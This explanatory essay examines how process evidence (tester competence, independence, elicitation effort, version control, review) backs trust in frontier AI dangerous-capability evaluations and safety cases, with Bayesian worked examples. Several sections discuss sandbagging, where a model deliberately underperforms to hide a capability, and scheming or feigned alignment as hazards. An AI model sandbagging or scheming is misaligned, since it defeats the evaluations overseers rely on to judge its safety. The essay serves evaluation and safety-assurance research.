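# Process evidence as backing for trust in frontier model evaluation results

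## Dangerous capability tests and the two kinds of evidence behind them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its time. The companies that build these models run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether each new model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The companies publish the results, usually in a document called a system card, and use them to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, so they have to judge the results partly by how the company produced them.

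Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical case. Firms that make DNA to order screen their orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would pass this screening and still assemble into a virus. The test covers ten pathogens and has five criteria for each. A model reaches Anthropic's lowest level of concern if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen.

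That score is well below the line, but an outside reader has several reasons to ask whether the model lacks the ability. The model may have refused to cooperate, the testers may have given it poor tools, or they may have tested a different version from the one on sale. The scoring may also be wrong. Anthropic itself warns that the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not yield a working virus, and it plans to drop the test from later cards. The reader cannot settle these questions by rerunning the test, because Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations.

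### Thresholds, proxy tasks and elicitation

The level of concern in this example is a cutoff on one test, but company policies usually use the word "threshold" more broadly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes capability thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. Such a threshold describes what a model could do in the world, so someone has to decide which test results would count as crossing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it wants to match each threshold with a set of evaluations and define in advance which results lie above it. Thresholds can be less clearly defined in practice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary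 on the card for Anthropic's next model, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company's judgement on biological weapons but asked what higher number would have changed it.

Testers can rarely measure a harmful activity directly because trying it would be dangerous, so they substitute a proxy task that they can run safely. The DNA test, for example, doesn't involve building a virus. In many cybersecurity tests, the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text that the testers have hidden in a computer system they control, and finding it stands in for breaking into a real target. AISI adds that evaluators need to validate a proxy carefully, with clear evidence and help from domain experts. Otherwise, they may learn little about the harm from a score on the proxy.

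A model's score also depends on how testers use the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can reword the instructions, adjust the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, train the model further on similar tasks, get round its safeguards, or build software that lets it use tools and make repeated attempts. If they do too little of this, the model scores below its real ability, which is called underelicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. It is uncertain how close any tester can get to a model's full ability. AISI wrote that it had a long way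 to go before it could claim that its own methods came close to the most a well-motivated actor could achieve.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

A low score is a reason to release a model only as part of an argument. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write such arguments as safety cases, which use structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers do the same. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and the developer must state the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective in their illustrative sketch is to keep the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The sketch allows a margin for improvements after release, including a year of better prompting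 and software, and requires a new safety case once improvements have used up that margin.

Claims-arguments-evidence notation is a common way to set out a safety case. A claim is a statement that the developer wants others to accept, such as "this model cannot carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own". Evidence includes test results, expert reports and records. An argument explains why this evidence, if sound, is enough for the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a full diagram looks like a tree, with the claim about safety at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

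The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, according to which the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. It has four steps:

1. To cause the harm, the model would need a certain capability.
2. A model with that capability would score above a certain line on a certain test.
3. This model scored below the line.
4. The model therefore lacks the capability and cannot cause the harm.

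Researchers have drafted an argument of this type for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has made one for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument from outside the company.

Step 3 is a measurement, but step 2 is a claim about the test, and repeating the test on the same model under the same conditions does not support that claim. If capable models often score low, because testers elicit too little of their ability or the scoring is faulty, then a low score is weak evidence of inability. AISI makes a similar point about red teams, the groups that developers ask to attack their safety measures. A red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence for the safeguard only if there is a positive argument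 that the search was reliable, for instance that the team was capable and had good incentives.

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt some part of a case. Defeaters come in three kinds, according to the part in doubt:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Another team, say, gets the model to complete the dangerous task.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a bug in the grading program that marked correct answers as wrong.
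- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. The score is accurate, but the testers denied the model tools that a real attacker would have.

An undermining or undercutting defeater removes one of the developer's reasons for believing the claim, but the claim may still be true, and the developer may be able to recover that reason with better information about the test. A rebutting defeater is harder to remove, because once someone has seen the model do the task, no description of the original testing procedure can restore the claim that the model can't do it.

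### The reading and the laboratory

Medical tests show the difference between a result and the facts about how it was produced. Suppose a laboratory reports that a patient's fasting blood glucose is 5.0 millimoles per litre. This is reassuring, because doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 7.0 or above. But blood cells keep consuming glucose after a nurse draws the sample, so a tube left untreated for several hours will give a reading that is too low, even if the machine is accurate. A careful doctor with reason to doubt the result would want to know how the staff handled the tube, when they last calibrated the machine, whether they were properly trained, and whether the tube had the right name on it.

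The reading is direct evidence. For an AI model, direct evidence consists of measurements: scores, trial outcomes, and transcripts of what the model did. The laboratory's records are process evidence, meaning facts about how the measurements were made. In the DNA example, the direct evidence is the score of one pathogen in ten. The process evidence includes the fact that SecureBio designed the test and Anthropic's report that the model tended to refuse such tasks, which is why several of the published scores come from an earlier version without safeguards.

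Process evidence can include measurements. A laboratory checks its machine with control samples of known glucose content, and an AI tester can run an evaluation on a model already known to have the capability, to see whether the test detects it. Both checks measure the instrument. They help determine how far to trust a patient's reading, but nobody could work out the patient's glucose from them.

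### Data, warrant and backing

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin provided terms for this relation in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Harry's birthplace is the data. A critic may accept it and still ask why it supports the claim. The answer is a general rule, which Toulmin calls the warrant: a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the critic then asks why anyone should accept the rule, the answer is the British nationality statutes of the time, which Toulmin calls the backing. The statutes do not mention Harry, but without them his birthplace would not establish his nationality. Toulmin also allowed for exceptions. The conclusion holds only "presumably", since Harry's parents might both have been foreigners.

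In an inability argument, the low score is the data, and the claim is that the model lacks the capability. The warrant is step 2 above, that a model with the capability would have scored higher on this test. Process evidence is part of the backing for that warrant. The warrant is easier to accept if skilled testers spent weeks trying to raise the score and failed than if one person ran the test once with default settings.

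Process evidence is an imperfect fit for the role of backing. Some of it supports the data before it supports the warrant, such as records showing that a score came from the right version of the model. It also can't supply all the backing. Even a full account of the testing procedure would not establish whether success at designing DNA fragments in a simulated test tracks the ability to make a working virus, because that is a question about biology.

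Toulmin's scheme also helps explain a restriction that Buhl and colleagues place on safety cases. They hold that the objective of a safety case must be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and cannot be a statement about process, such as their example "the system was tested with SOTA [state-of-the-art] techniques". Such a statement can back the step from a result to a conclusion about safety, but it includes neither the result nor the conclusion.

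Process evidence about model evaluations falls into five kinds, each of which addresses a different doubt.

| Process evidence | Doubt it addresses | Counterpart in the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The testers may have lacked the skill to build the test or to recognise a dangerous answer. | Staff training records |
| Independence | The testers may have had an interest in a low score. | A laboratory with no stake in the diagnosis |
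| Elicitation effort | The model may be able to do more than the testers got out of it. | Handling of the tube before analysis |
| Version control | The score may belong to a different version of the model from the one in use. | The name on the tube |
| Review | A mistake in the test or in its interpretation may have escaped notice. | A second signature on the result |

Several of these already appear in developers' documents and in templates for them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and independent external assessors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and independent external testing.

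### How developers use the tests in release decisions

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer more often adds protections than withholds the model. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, or saved versions of a model's weights, during training. It then bases its risk judgment on the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. The evidence comes from automated tests, expert probing for dangerous abilities, outside assessments, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not.

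Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher. For the lower threshold, the company now relies on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to help with such weapons. These include automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get exemptions from those filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic released the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards and is for everyone, and as Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successor in November.

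Where Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed a threshold, its argument still rests on the model's low capability, and the supporting measurements are sometimes hard to see. A model reaches the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the best human scores on many of them. The most important factor in its judgment that the model had not crossed the threshold was the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. The company also cites internal measures that do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of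 progress due to AI, and reports that outside testing by METR produced consistent findings. It removed many of those internal measures from the public version of its risk report as too sensitive, so outside readers get Anthropic's conclusion and a description of how the company reached it, but only part of the measurements.

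## Where process evidence sits in an argument about one model

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks step by step. The template concerns a hypothetical model, so the places for scores are left blank. It uses claims-arguments-evidence notation and labels each part with a letter (C for a claim, E for evidence, D for a defeater) and a number for its level in the diagram. An "x" marks a side-claim, a claim that some step in the argument is sound. Side-claims have the same role as Toulmin's warrants, and most of the process evidence in the template supports them.

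### From the top claim to the score

The top claim of the cyber argument is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. Goemans and colleagues divide this into claims about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack method that does not exist yet, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

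For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. Claim C3.1 is that the AI model cannot make this person as good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in the target's computer systems as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

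The developer first uses process evidence to justify its choice of risk models (E3.1). It can cite work by an authoritative third party or ask outsiders to validate its own, which addresses the doubt that it overlooked a serious risk. Outsiders may miss risks too, because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities.

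The developer then has to replace the claim about real infrastructure with one about proxy tasks. The template has two sets of flag-finding challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, and each set has score thresholds that correspond to levels of attacker. The replacement works only if the tasks predict success against real targets and the thresholds are in the right places. The evidence for these conditions (E5.1 and E5.2) consists of experiments and expert estimates. Ideally, the developer would set the thresholds by giving the tasks to non-experts and apprentices, with only internet search to help them, and recording their scores.

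Process evidence cannot supply those baselines. Its narrower use here is to address the concern that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues propose having outsiders validate the choice or following a shared task standard. An outside expert's approval gives a reader some reason to think that nobody rigged the selection.

The next choice is the evaluation setup. The model can work alone, work with an evaluator who gives it hints, or help human participants in an uplift trial. A single setup may not cover the risk, because a technically skilled attacker might achieve more by building software around the model than by chatting with it. The developer supports its choice with expert input (E6.1), which can again include outside validation.

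The result (C7.1), the model's score in a given setup, is at the bottom of the argument. Only a measurement can fill this node. The developer can place an independent review or a secondary analysis (E7.1) beside it, which is meant to rule out serious errors in running or interpreting the evaluation. A reviewer may find a mistake that invalidates the score. If not, the score stays the same, but the reader has more reason to trust it.

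### The claim that testers elicited enough

The result also depends on a side-claim that the testers did not underelicit the model's ability (C7.x). The template splits this into the claims that there was no "prosaic" underelicitation, in which the testers do too little (C8.1), and no sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs below its ability (C8.2). How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest effort may be adequate if the attacker is a data analyst, but a hostile state calls for the best methods available.

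The evidence for C8.1 varies in how directly it bears on the model. Testers can document their work and give it, with transcripts of individual runs, to an independent reviewer, who might notice that the model failed a task only because a tool crashed. They can also show that they followed published elicitation guidelines, such as METR's. An audit of how the company manages quality, for example against the standard ISO/IEC 42001, is further removed from the model than either. Goemans and colleagues group guidelines and audits together (E8.1) as more indirect evidence. The findings of such an audit would be much the same whether or not the model was capable, so they can do little to show whether it is.

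Fine-tuning (E8.3) is different because it produces a new measurement. The testers train the model on examples of successful work and see whether its score rises. This matters most for sandbagging, because a skilled and honest team could follow good procedure and still record a low score from a model that was deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning can also fail if the examples are poor or the model does not apply them to new tasks. Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but that judgement does not carry over to models two years newer.

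### Separating the risk argument from the confidence argument

The template puts a test score, a review of the score and an audit of the company into one diagram, and all of them count as evidence. Thirteen years earlier, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), had criticised this kind of mixing in safety cases generally. They proposed writing two linked arguments:

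- The risk argument, which they call the safety argument, contains only claims about the system and how it avoids causing harm. Test reports appear in it as evidence or context.
- The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the risk argument. Many of its claims are about process, such as the quality of the test plan or the control of versions.

The two arguments connect at "assurance claim points". Each is a label on a link in the risk argument, pointing to the reasons for trusting that link. At each point, the developer gives those reasons, identifies what it still does not know, and argues that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the argument depends little on that point.

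Hawkins and colleagues divide the link between a claim and a piece of evidence into two questions: whether the evidence is trustworthy, meaning free of errors, and whether it is appropriate, meaning relevant to the claim. They observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. This is a reason to keep the two apart, because a developer could document at length that a test ran correctly without ever explaining why it was the right test.

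Mixing safety and confidence arguments hides gaps because people writing a single argument tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and a missing step becomes hard to notice as the argument grows. Suppose a program must always return a value, but nobody has analysed its code for infinite loops. In a separate confidence argument, the developer has to name the missing analysis as a gap and judge how likely it is that the analysis would have found a loop. In a mixed argument, evidence of competent staff and tidy records can take the place of that analysis and make the claim look well supported.

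There is little evidence that separation works better in practice. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical insulin pump and report only that arguments were clearer and shorter in their preliminary experience. Even so, *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, recommends separate arguments for risk, confidence and conformance with standards.

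### One branch of the template redrawn

The branch of the cyber template about finding vulnerabilities shows what the separation changes. Its risk argument is short, and both claims are about the model:

1. The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
2. Claim 1 holds because the model cannot help such a person reach apprentice level on the vulnerability discovery tasks.
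3. The evidence for claim 2 is the scores and transcripts from the test runs.

The confidence argument attaches to this at three places.

| Link in the risk argument | What the developer must justify | Support from measurement | Support from process evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From claim 2 to claim 1 | The tasks and threshold reflect real attacks. | Scores of real non-experts and apprentices | Outside validation of the task choice |
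| From the scores to claim 2: appropriateness | A more capable model would have scored higher. | Scores after fine-tuning | Review of the elicitation record; use of guidelines |
| From the scores to claim 2: trustworthiness | The scores are correct and belong to this model. | Secondary analysis of the results | Independent review; version records |

One entry in the table is new, because Goemans and colleagues describe no node for evidence that the testers ran the same version of the model that the developer will release. Hawkins and colleagues list testing the wrong version as an ordinary way for test evidence to fail, so a confidence argument built on their pattern would have to address it. *Using Process Models in System Assurance* (Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly, 2016) provides a more detailed pattern for the trustworthiness of a single piece of evidence. It covers the people, tools, techniques,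 inputs and outputs involved, and it includes version numbers.

The redrawn version also moves the audit of the company. In the template, the audit supports the claim of adequate elicitation, alongside fine-tuning, so a developer with an audit and a checklist of guidelines but no fine-tuning results could still put something under that claim. In the redrawn version, the audit mainly supports trustworthiness, and the missing fine-tuning results leave an empty cell.

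The template also includes, as an assumption, the side-claim that prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging are the only important sources of underelicitation (C8.x). Under the scheme of Hawkins and colleagues, the developer would have to argue for this claim, because identifying the remaining uncertainties is part of every confidence argument.

A developer can accept an uncertainty that hardly affects its argument. Goemans and colleagues warn, for example, that a state may have private data that would improve the model more than the evaluators' fine-tuning did. That would be a serious gap in an argument about a state, but it hardly affects an argument about a data analyst with $1,000.

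The original template already partly separates the two arguments. Its side-claims mark many of the places where a confidence argument would attach, and it lists underelicitation as a specific doubt. Redrawing it mainly makes it harder to substitute one kind of support for another.

### The dispute over process and product in software safety

Safety engineers have argued for years about how far good procedure can stand in for measurement. The problem arose, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety*, because testing before release can generally demonstrate only that software fails no more than about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Civil aviation aims for one failure in a billion flying hours where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours of testing, or 114,155 years, according to an estimate they take from Butler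 and Finelli (1991).

Standards dealt with this by prescribing how engineers should build the software. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, the highest level corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. Software developers cannot measure such a rate, so they follow the stricter process the standard assigns to that level. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, likewise set more objectives for more critical software, but it explicitly stated that meeting them did not establish a failure rate. Compliance still substituted for measurement, because developers who had followed the process could claim sufficient assurance that the software performed its safety function.

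Habli and colleagues call the distance between a good process and a low failure rate a "large inductive gap". They cite two earlier critics. The safety engineer Felix Redmill argued that the choice of processes for each level rested on value judgements. John McDermid found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produced software with lower failure rates, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

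In the early 2000s, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, proposed starting from the evidence instead of the process. They distinguished three types:

- Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. An example is a calculation of the longest time that a program can take to respond.
- Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound. It would include records that the calculation used the delivered version and that the analysts were competent.
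- Reinforcement evidence extends direct evidence to a stricter goal than it could support alone. A record of how similar systems have performed in service is one example.

They held that each lowest-level goal in a safety case normally needs both direct and backing evidence. The two kinds of evidence play the same roles in an inability argument.

Habli and colleagues kept a substantial role for process within this scheme. In one example, a team tests missile software by checking its outputs without looking at the code. The process argument covers the team's qualifications, its independence from the designers, and whether the tests addressed every safety requirement and ran on the final code. A separate product argument covers why passing the tests is evidence that the missile will not launch too early. The more the product argument depends on a piece of evidence, the more rigorous the process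 that produced it has to be.

The critics' reasoning was stronger than their data. Weaver and colleagues noted that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents and that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, which makes it hard to show whether strict processes work. They had also not yet tested their own scheme, though they planned to compare it with the existing standards. Their objection still holds, because following a process does not by itself establish that the product is safe. The SCSC guidance likewise states that conformance with a standard is often a necessary part of an assurance case but never sufficient.

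Process evidence about model evaluations concerns how testers measured a model, while the software dispute was mostly about how engineers built a product. Careful testing directly affects whether a score is reliable, so it takes fewer steps to infer a reliable score from careful testing than a safe product from careful building.

### Decisions made before the final tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems when testing it for release. It contrasts this with established industries, where safety comes from decisions throughout a system's life. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made sound design choices, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for their safety. An AI safety case would similarly cover choices about training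 data, the design of the model, and what happens after release.

Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template places evidence directly beneath the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks (C2.2), with no argument in between. The evidence consists of arrangements for monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown. None of it concerns what the model can do or how that was measured, so it cannot serve as backing for a score. The missing argument would have to show that the developer could respond before serious harm occurred. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might come too fast for the developer to respond, and that developers have strong incentives against withdrawing a model.

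The broader criticism only partly fits the template, which Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited to release decisions and which includes monitoring after release. The comparison with engines is also imperfect. An engine has to work reliably in more conditions than anyone can test, so much of the argument for its reliability rests on its design history. An inability argument is about something the model cannot do, and if it really can't, the reason makes no difference to the harm. The model's development history can still make a low score easier to believe. For instance, if the developer removed most material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, a low score on tasks about pathogens is less likely to result from poor elicitation.

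That would use development history as backing, but Feakins and colleagues mainly want to make controls part of the main argument. In their example, the top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and two hazards sit beneath it: that the model helps with CBRN weapons, and that it only appears to share its developer's aims. The argument for each hazard covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. These controls are a separate ground for safety because they are supposed to reduce the danger itself, not merely the doubt about a measurement.

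The rule that Hawkins and colleagues set for risk arguments helps to test this proposal. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data belongs in the risk argument, since it could prevent harm by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. But "the developer filtered the data" describes what the developer did. The corresponding claim about the system is that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, and someone has to test the model to support it. Without that test, the argument has the same gap between process and product that Habli, who also co-wrote the 2026 critique, described in 2010.

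Feakins and colleagues take measurement into account. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They also accept that filtering cannot remove all dangerous knowledge and that developers need further safeguards. If each control needs its own test, their approach calls for more direct evidence than a single round of tests before release would provide, as well as process evidence about each test.

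The established industries are a less reliable example than the critique suggests. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists assurance after the fact, confirmation bias and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current safety case practice. The first is close to the problem Feakins and colleagues find in frontier AI.

Their criticism is strongest when the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, as with Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The argument then depends on whether the safeguards work and will keep working, so evidence from after release becomes part of the case for safety. To avoid mixing the arguments again, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes that engineers put this evidence in a separate operational argument and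 link that argument to specific points in the risk argument, as they would a confidence argument.

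## How much confidence process evidence can add

A model can score low because it lacks the dangerous capability or because the evaluation missed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a reader's estimate should change when process evidence makes a miss less likely. The numbers in the worked example are hypothetical.

### The calculation

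The example starts with three probabilities:

- p is the prior, the probability that the model is dangerous before anyone sees the score. "Dangerous" here means that the model has the capability under test.
- s is the chance that a model without the capability scores low.
- m is the miss rate, the chance that a model with the capability scores low anyway.

Let p be 0.3, s 0.95 and m 0.35, and imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 300 dangerous models, 105 score low. Of the 700 harmless ones, 665 score low. So 770 models score low, and 105 of them, or 13.6%, are dangerous. In general:

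P(dangerous given a low score) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

Process evidence enters through m. Skilled and careful testers miss a capability less often than careless ones, but an outside reader doesn't know for certain which sort of evaluation took place. If q is the probability that the testers ran the evaluation well, then:

m = q × m(good) + (1 − q) × m(poor)

Suppose a well-run evaluation misses the capability 10% of the time and a poorly run one 60% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about the process might set q at 0.5, which gives the miss rate of 0.35 used above.

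| What the reader has | q | Miss rate | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process evidence but no score | 0.9 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Low score, process unknown | 0.5 | 0.35 | 13.6% |
| Low score, good process evidence | 0.9 | 0.15 | 6.3% |
| Low score, certainty that the process was good | 1 | 0.10 | 4.3% |
| Low score on a better test, where m(good) is 0.02, with good process evidence | 0.9 | 0.078 | 3.4% |

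Good process evidence more than halves the remaining risk, from 13.6% to 6.3%. But even complete certainty about the process leaves 4.3%, because a well-run evaluation still misses one dangerous model in ten. Only a better test can lower that floor. (Why miss rates stay high in practice is a separate problem, which concerns faults in the measurement itself.)

Without a score, the process evidence doesn't change the reader's estimate. A dangerous model is as likely as a harmless one to have skilled testers, so learning that the testers were skilled leaves the estimate at 30%.

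The benefit also depends on how much a bad process weakens the evaluation. If a poorly run evaluation missed only 15% of dangerous models instead of 60%, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the final probability by less than one percentage point. Process evidence also matters little after a high score. Even with the 60% miss rate, the same increase in q would raise the probability that the model is dangerous only from 85% to 88%.

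### How far records can raise q

Readers seldom observe the process directly. They usually judge it from a document, such as a description of the testers' methods. To raise q, the probability that the process was good, from 0.5 to 0.9, the document has to be nine times as likely to come from a good process as from a poor one. If it is only twice as likely, q rises to 0.67 and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 13.6% to 10.7%.

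A polished account of testing may be becoming weaker evidence that the testing was good, because a careless team may now be able to produce one as easily as a careful team. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but they warn that AI-generated documents can now look coherent without any such understanding behind them.

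### When the quality of the process depends on the danger

The formula assumes that process quality is independent of whether the model is dangerous. This can fail in either direction.

A developer may test less well when a bad result is more likely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes safety cases as a form of motivated reasoning, since developers may be trying to show that their system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. Confirmation bias could lead them to choose proxy tasks less likely to bring out the capability. Suppose that testers do good work on 90% of harmless models but only 60% of dangerous ones. Testing then misses 30% of dangerous models, and a low score leaves an 11.9% probability that the model is dangerous. A reader who assumed good work on 90% of both kinds would calculate 6.3%, only about half as much.

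The opposite can happen if a developer tests most thoroughly when its staff are already worried. With the two percentages swapped, a reader who learns only that the testing was thorough should raise the probability of danger from 30% to 39%. In this case, process evidence is informative about the model only because it reveals what the developer suspected.

Sandbagging also violates the assumption, because only a model that has the capability can hide it. In their review of DeepMind's scheming case, Barrett and colleagues object that the tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chose not to act on it. If both would get the same low score, the score gives testers almost no evidence about which one they have.

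### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, has a more general way to describe what a piece of evidence contributes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set out three perspectives on a case. The positive perspective covers whether the argument is logically sound and rests on weighty evidence. The negative perspective covers the search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and attempts to resolve them. The third covers residual doubts, which someone must assess and knowingly accept. The aim is an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

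High confidence in a claim does not show that the evidence justifies it, because the reader may have believed the claim already. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend comparing belief before and after the evidence. For a claim C and evidence E, they give two simple measures, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Ellery Eells:

Keynes(C, E) = log(P(C given E) / P(C))

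Eells(C, E) = P(C given E) − P(C)

In the example, C, the claim that the model lacks the capability, starts with a probability of 70%. A low score raises this to 86.4% when q is 0.5, so Eells' measure is 0.16. When q is 0.9, Eells' measure is 0.24. The same increase in q raises the ratio inside Keynes' logarithm from 1.23 to 1.34. Both measures are zero for process evidence without a score.

Neither measure shows the full effect of process evidence on the test, since a claim that starts at 70% has little room to rise. A third measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking, captures how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. It is the logarithm of the ratio P(E given C) / P(E given not C), here s/m. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 increases this ratio from 2.7 to 6.3, regardless of the reader's initial belief.

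Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", much as Hawkins and colleagues distinguish trustworthy evidence from appropriate evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with bullet holes in American warplanes that had returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine 1.11. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engine had not come back to be counted, and recommended armour where there were no holes. Checks on the counting would have supported the measured claim, that the fuselage had the most damage, but would not have revealed the mistake in the useful claim, that the fuselage was the place to put armour.

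### What a second test adds

Developers often follow an internal evaluation with an external one. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for the value of a second item of evidence, E2, to someone who already has the first, E1:

P(C given E1 and E2) / P(C given E1) = P(E2 given C and E1) / P(E2 given E1)

A second item of evidence multiplies confidence in a claim by a large factor when its result would be expected if the claim were true but is otherwise surprising, even to someone who knows the first result. More passed tests of the same type are not surprising, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that is "diverse". For instance, software engineers can analyze the code as well as run it.

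If an internal test has a q of 0.5, a low score leaves confidence that the model is harmless at 86.4%. An outside team then runs its own test, also with a q of 0.5 but with separate tasks and tools, and gets another low score. The chance of that second score was 95% if the model is harmless and 86.8% given only the first score. Multiplying the earlier confidence by the ratio of these chances, 1.09, raises it to 94.5%, which leaves a 5.5% probability that the model is dangerous. If good process evidence puts q at 0.9 for the external test, that probability is 2.4%.

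Suppose that both teams use the same elicitation software, so that both tests are good or both are poor. A dangerous model that passed the first test has a 53% chance of passing the second, compared with 35% when the teams worked separately, because the first miss suggests that the tests are poor. After two low scores, the probability of danger is 8.1% instead of 5.5%. In the extreme case, the second test has exactly the same flaw and always repeats the first result. The factor is then 1, and the probability of danger stays at 13.6% however many times the test is repeated.

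This gives process evidence a second use. Readers can tell which of these figures is closest to the truth if a record shows that the external team chose its own tasks and built its own tools, but not if they are told only that an outside organisation "confirmed" the result.

### Multiplying doubts through a whole argument

A safety case has many steps, each uncertain. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate overall confidence in part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber safety case template. That part covers the response to novel attacks after release, not a test score. Its main claim is that the developer could detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This rests on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another day.

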